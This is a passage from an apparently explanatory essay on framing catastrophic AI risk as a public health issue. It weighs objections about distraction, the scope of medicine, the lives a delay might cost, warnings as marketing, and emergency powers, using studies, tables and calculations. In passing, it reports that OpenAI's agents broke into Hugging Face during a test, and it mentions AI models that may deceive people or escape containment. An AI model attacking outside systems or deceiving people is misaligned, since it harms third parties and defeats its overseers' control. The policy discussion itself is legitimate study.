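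But the figure for doctors was 67% in 2021, so it fell by 14 percentage points, or about a fifth, in three years. Ball says the reasons are uncertain, although the fall coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic and its bitter disputes over vaccines. Trust in individual doctors also may not extend to health agencies. Ball describes growing distrust of public health in particular, so a warning about AI from a government health department might be less convincing than the same warning from a family doctor.

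The poll asked about honesty and ethics, and a patient can think her doctor honest without believing that he understands computers. Many people didn't believe doctors about vaccines, even though doctors had relevant training and results from large trials. Doctors would have neither when talking about superintelligence. If they made confident predictions that turned out wrong, they might also lose some of the trust they need when they recommend a vaccine.

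Doctors may be able to protect that trust by explaining what they know well. Ball cites a randomised trial in which a simple video about how hospitals allocate scarce care increased trust in the system among both the public and health workers. A doctor could similarly explain what her hospital would do if its computers failed for a month, and which patients would be in danger first. She wouldn't need to predict whether an AI would cause the failure.

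## What are the objections to treating AI risk as a public health problem?

Most of the objections would still matter if misaligned AI were dangerous. They concern what health professionals would neglect, whether the subject is their business, what would be lost through delay, who gains from the warnings, and what governments might do in an emergency. Others dispute the risk itself. One is that nobody can falsify a forecast of extinction. Another is that people will have many chances to intervene before an AI can kill them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's version, that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is simple: "don't build one". But several companies are trying to build superintelligence, so somebody would have to stop them, which makes Pinker's advice closer to a case for prevention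 than a reason to ignore the danger.

### Distraction from present harm

Health ministries have a limited number of inspectors, and parliaments have limited time to pass laws. If they use these to prevent a disaster that may never happen, hospitals will go on using biased algorithms. Talk of extinction can also make the harm from those algorithms look trivial. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (BMJ, 2024) sums up the effect: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Measuring harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) makes the problem worse, because even a small chance of extinction outweighs any harm that one hospital's software could do.

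Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop AI, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that the idea lets a small, similar group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), the editorial called for governments to consult researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk. The Marginal Revolution post complained that the editorial dismissed fears about AGI without engaging with them.

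Alex Hanna, who studies AI and labour, and the linguist Emily Bender go further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They call the AI companies' reports on existential risk pseudoscience that directs regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They dispute the risk itself as well as the attention it gets, because they think chatbots produce fluent text without understanding anything. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so whether or not they understood what they were doing, so a lack of understanding would not make such systems safe.

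Another objection concerns whose suffering counts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the global North worry about future suffering while ignoring people who are suffering now. Its example is misinformation in Kenya, which was a problem before chatbots existed.

#### Replies to Nature

The philosopher Huw Price replied to the editorial that, in risk management, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had been aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100.

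For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests a limit of roughly one in 10 million, about the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. Even the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% is 12,000 times that limit. He therefore thinks people who want to dismiss the danger have a much heavier burden of proof than those who want to investigate it.

Someone could abuse this rule by inventing a disaster so large that it outweighs everything else, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny, which is true, although those probabilities are opinions. His argument is a good reason to keep talking about an AI catastrophe, but it doesn't show how a health ministry should divide its budget between preventing one and dealing with biased software.

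Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that the ministry often doesn't have to choose between present and future harms, because both have the same causes. Developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend, and competition pushes companies to release them too early. Their examples include the American care algorithm and the Dutch tax administration, which used AI risk profiles when it wrongly accused families of fraud and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. Brauner and Chan propose independent audits, public oversight of computing power and more public funding for safety research.

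Audits support this reply only in part. A single law could require AI companies to allow audits, but auditors would need patients' records to find racial bias and access to a model's training to find out whether it deceives people. Each investigation takes time and money. Brauner and Chan accept that the two problems sometimes require different work.

#### Testing the effect on public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction make people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants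 then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
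|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of 69 tests would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. Only one result, the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, points towards distraction. It just misses the threshold and did not recur in the third and largest study. In every group of that study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

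These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about governments, because a participant can rate those harms and the danger in the headlines equally highly, but a minister has to divide a limited budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

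Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that concern about catastrophic AI risk distracts politicians from current harms, and found little. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. California passed a law on catastrophic risk the following year, but that shows only that a state can deal with both. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so he is not a neutral judge. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased text from training data may help people now without making a loss of control over AI less likely.

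Public health shows little sign of distraction so far, since British specialists surveyed by Roy-Highley and colleagues mentioned bias far more often than rogue AI. Nature's argument about a race has more support. Prothom Alo reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, said the company stays in the race because it believes nobody else will act responsibly. If he is right, fear of AI has given at least one company a reason to build it faster.

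The evidence therefore weighs against the objection that concern about catastrophic AI risk distracts the public from present harms. The claim that it distracts governments and companies remains unproven. Researchers could test that claim by tracking budgets over several years to see whether funding for work on present harms falls when spending on catastrophic risk rises.

### Scope and authority

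Road design, interest rates and wars all affect how many people die. If all of them are public health problems, the label doesn't help a health ministry decide which to work on. It may also encourage doctors to give opinions on subjects they never studied. This objection is only to the framing, since an engineer could be very worried about misaligned AI and still want doctors to leave the problem to engineers.

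#### The WHO and nuclear weapons

A court considered a similar problem in 1996. Three years earlier, the World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, had asked the International Court of Justice whether a country that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, in view of the effects on health and the environment. International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) reprints the Assembly's reasoning, which ran roughly as follows:

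1. No health service could do much for the victims of even one nuclear weapon.
2. Prevention is therefore the only suitable response.
3. Prevention requires clarity about whether the law allows anyone to use these weapons.
4. The WHO should therefore ask the Court.

The Court refused to answer, by 11 votes to three. A specialised United Nations agency may ask for an opinion only on a legal question that arises within the scope of its activities. The judges accepted that the WHO was allowed to request opinions and that the question was a legal one, even though it was also political. But they found the question too weakly connected to the WHO's functions. They relied on the "principle of speciality", under which an international organisation has only the powers that governments gave it for its particular purpose.

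The argument for a medical duty to act on AI has the same structure as the Assembly's argument. Doctors could not treat the victims of a global catastrophe, so they must help prevent it. Prevention requires aligned AI, so alignment becomes a medical concern. The objection is that if medicine covers everything needed to prevent deaths, it also covers missile design and the training of diplomats.

The ruling has limits as a precedent. It interpreted the WHO's constitution and does not bind medical journals or doctors' organisations such as IPPNW. It also did not stop the WHO from studying what nuclear weapons do to people, as it had since the 1980s. On the same day, the Court answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly, so the subject was not the obstacle. In the equivalent arrangement for AI, the WHO would estimate the effects of a disaster while governments decided which models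 a company may train.

#### Research on gun violence

In 1996, the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". Supporters of gun rights said that guns were not a disease and that the agency was presenting advocacy as science. Researchers replied that they were counting deaths and looking for risk factors, as they would for car crashes. The ban did not cover research on guns, but the agency largely stopped funding it, and Congress did not set aside money for it again until the 2020 budget.

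The dispute suggests that health agencies are safest when they measure harm and let others choose the laws, but that they can lose their funding even for measuring harm if politicians see it as advocacy. An agency that demanded a moratorium on AGI could lose the money it needs to study chatbots and suicide.

The best reply to the objection that health bodies lack expertise in AI is that they judge consequences rather than engineering. An epidemiologist doesn't need to know how a gun works to discover whether people who keep one at home are more likely to die. The same is true of chatbots and hospital algorithms. A researcher who knew nothing about machine learning could still have compared how ill Black and White patients were when a hospital algorithm gave them the same score.

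This reply is much weaker for a loss of control over AI, because health experts can estimate the size of such a disaster but not its probability. The Lancet Commission had to rely on forecasters for the probability. Doctors can stay within their expertise by saying which part of an estimate is theirs, but the disagreement about AI is over the probability.

Much of the objection would lose its force if the label were narrower. It could apply only where health data or health workers would help detect, prevent or limit a harm. Chatbots that worsen psychosis would qualify, as would preparations for an engineered pandemic. Designing a secure test environment for AI agents would not, even though a failure there might kill more people than the chatbots or the pandemic.

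### The lives a delay might cost

Precautions may also cause deaths. If advanced AI would cure diseases, some patients will die while they wait for it, and a doctor who counts only the people AI might kill is ignoring them. This is an objection to one policy, a pause or moratorium, so someone can make it while accepting both the danger and the public health framing.

Suppose that because of a year's delay, 3 million people die of illnesses that AI would have cured. That is about one in 20 of the deaths that now occur each year. The world has 8.3 billion people, so the delay would save as many lives as it cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by:

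3 million ÷ 8.3 billion = 0.036%, or about 0.04 percentage points

Three million may be far too low. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and hopes that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. If superintelligence could prevent all of them, the delay would need to lower the probability by 0.75 percentage points.

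Whether that is possible depends partly on the total risk, because a delay can't remove more danger than there is. The last two columns use the forecasts of the sceptics (0.12%) and the worried experts (20%):

| Deaths caused by a year's delay | Reduction needed to break even | Share of a 0.12% risk | Share of a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0.004 points | 3% | 0.02% |
| 3 million | 0.036 points | 30% | 0.2% |
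| 62 million | 0.75 points | impossible | 4% |

People who agree with the sceptics should probably oppose delaying AI unless they expect it to produce few cures. Those who agree with the worried experts should support a delay if a year of safety research would reduce the danger by 4%, even using the highest estimate of the harm the delay would cause.

The result also changes with the number of lives at stake. If the AI disaster killed a tenth of humanity instead of everyone, a delay that led to 3 million deaths would have to lower the disaster's probability by 0.36 percentage points. If we also count a trillion people who might be born over the next 10,000 years, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.0003 percentage points would be enough.

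#### How much would patients lose?

The number of lives lost to a delay depends on which AI systems governments delay. Under the moratorium that McCoy and colleagues want, companies could keep developing narrower systems that design drugs or read scans. If those systems found most of the cures anyway, the number would be much closer to 300,000 than to 62 million.

Slow clinical trials change when the deaths from delaying AI occur, but don't prevent them. If a cure would take ten years to reach patients, a year's delay means it takes eleven, and patients die during the extra year.

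Bostrom's calculation allows for much larger gains. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living for about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone, launching it immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

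If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. Both figures come from comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all, but many people who want a delay would accept superintelligence once it was safer.

Bostrom therefore also models when to launch, and usually finds that the best delay is a few years at most. Under many assumptions, he recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before its full release, because researchers could make the fastest progress on safety by studying the actual system. The pause would protect people only if developers could contain the system during it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, the stage at which Bostrom wants researchers to take their time.

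Bostrom's model also overstates the deaths during a short delay because, for simplicity, it gives everyone the same constant risk of death. With an average of 40 years of life remaining, that implies that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. The real figure, calculated from his own estimate of 170,000 deaths a day, is 0.75%. A delay of a year or two would therefore lead to less than a third as many deaths as his model implies, although the gap would narrow over longer delays as today's young people grew old.

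#### Who decides, and who gains?

Bostrom compares superintelligence to a dangerous heart operation for a patient who will otherwise die. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He also criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations and for assuming that people would gamble their lives on living to 1,000. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct view, all things considered, so his results are one part of a moral calculation and not a recommendation to launch.

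He does raise a question of fairness that people in public health can't easily dismiss. Old, sick and poor people have the least to lose if a launch goes wrong and may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one, so giving them priority favours launching earlier. But this assumes that they would get the cures. If rich countries benefit first, as Faerron Guzmán expects, poor people would face the danger immediately but wait much longer for the medicine.

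A delay could also increase other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, including those from synthetic biology, so delaying it would expose people to them for longer. If these risks amount to 0.05% a year and a safe superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by 0.05 percentage points just to keep the total risk the same. That is a larger reduction than would be needed to make up for 3 million deaths. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is more dangerous than all other existential risks combined.

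### Warnings as advertising

Prasad writes that he has never seen a business advertise so heavily with the message that it might kill its customers. He thinks the message works because people who believe AI could wipe out humanity will more readily believe it can give medical advice as well as their doctor. A doctor who repeats the warning may therefore be helping to sell a product that isn't ready for patients.

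Prasad adds that warnings can lead to rules that keep competitors out of the market. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* explains why established companies might want such rules. Most of what OpenAI needed to build ChatGPT was already in published research, so rivals could copy it. A new company may not be able to afford the licence and lawyers that a large one can.

These motives don't show that the warnings are false. Brauner and Chan point out that most people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction were academics who didn't work for AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. But a tobacco company's admission that cigarettes kill is credible because it drives away customers, while an AI company's warning may attract investors and so deserves less weight.

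AI companies' actions are better evidence than their statements of whether they believe their own warnings about extinction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if industry leaders really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. They haven't, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if it could not control the risks. But Prothom Alo reports that OpenAI halted the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, an expensive step if its warnings were only marketing. In July, more than 1,000 technology workers, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. The request could be sincere even if a slowdown would benefit the companies already in the lead.

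Prasad thinks the people who give these warnings believe them. His better argument is that sincere experts are often wrong. He gives the example of the geneticist Francis Collins, who promised that by 2015 doctors would use patients' genes to choose the right blood pressure pill.

The charge of hype is mainly a reason to distrust some of the people who warn about AI risk. It applies in part to the health literature, where Armitage, for example, cites several sources from AI companies. Doctors can respond by relying on evidence that companies had little wish to publicise, such as court records and the documents released to the Australian parliament. Whenever they warn about future systems, they can also say what current chatbots get wrong.

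### Emergency powers

Governments that declare a health emergency can close schools, restrict travel and confine people to their homes. Critics fear that calling AI a threat to public health, or to human survival, would give governments an excuse to use similar powers. Prasad thinks the response to COVID-19, including school closures and vaccine mandates, did more damage than the disease. He doesn't estimate the damage from the response or the disease, and the disease killed millions of people. But emergency measures can do serious harm even if his comparison is wrong.

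An AI emergency might have no obvious end. Officials can lift a quarantine when case counts fall, but no similar count would show that the danger from superintelligence had passed. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause in AI development could require a powerful system of control and push the world in a totalitarian direction. He adds that if governments exempted national security, development could move into the military, where the public would see less of it.

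Current proposals are much narrower than a lockdown. Brauner and Chan want governments to monitor large uses of computing power, and California's expert panel wants officials to be able to halt a dangerous model. These rules would restrict only a few companies with enormous data centres. If dangerous models could run on ordinary computers, enforcing the rules would be far more intrusive, because officials might have to search people's homes. This is an argument for acting while few organisations can build such systems, although a government could use the same argument to control almost any new technology.

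Public health also has some experience of limiting emergency powers. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless it extends them. A law could likewise make an order to shut down an AI model lapse unless a court renewed it, and could require the government to publish its evidence.

Talk of extinction makes such limits harder to defend, because almost any harm looks small beside the death of everyone. In the earlier example, lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01 points saves 40 million DALYs. A curfew that caused 10 million DALYs would seem justified if officials said it lowered the probability by that much. Nobody could check such a claim afterwards, so the law would have to make officials explain beforehand how the curfew would stop an AI.
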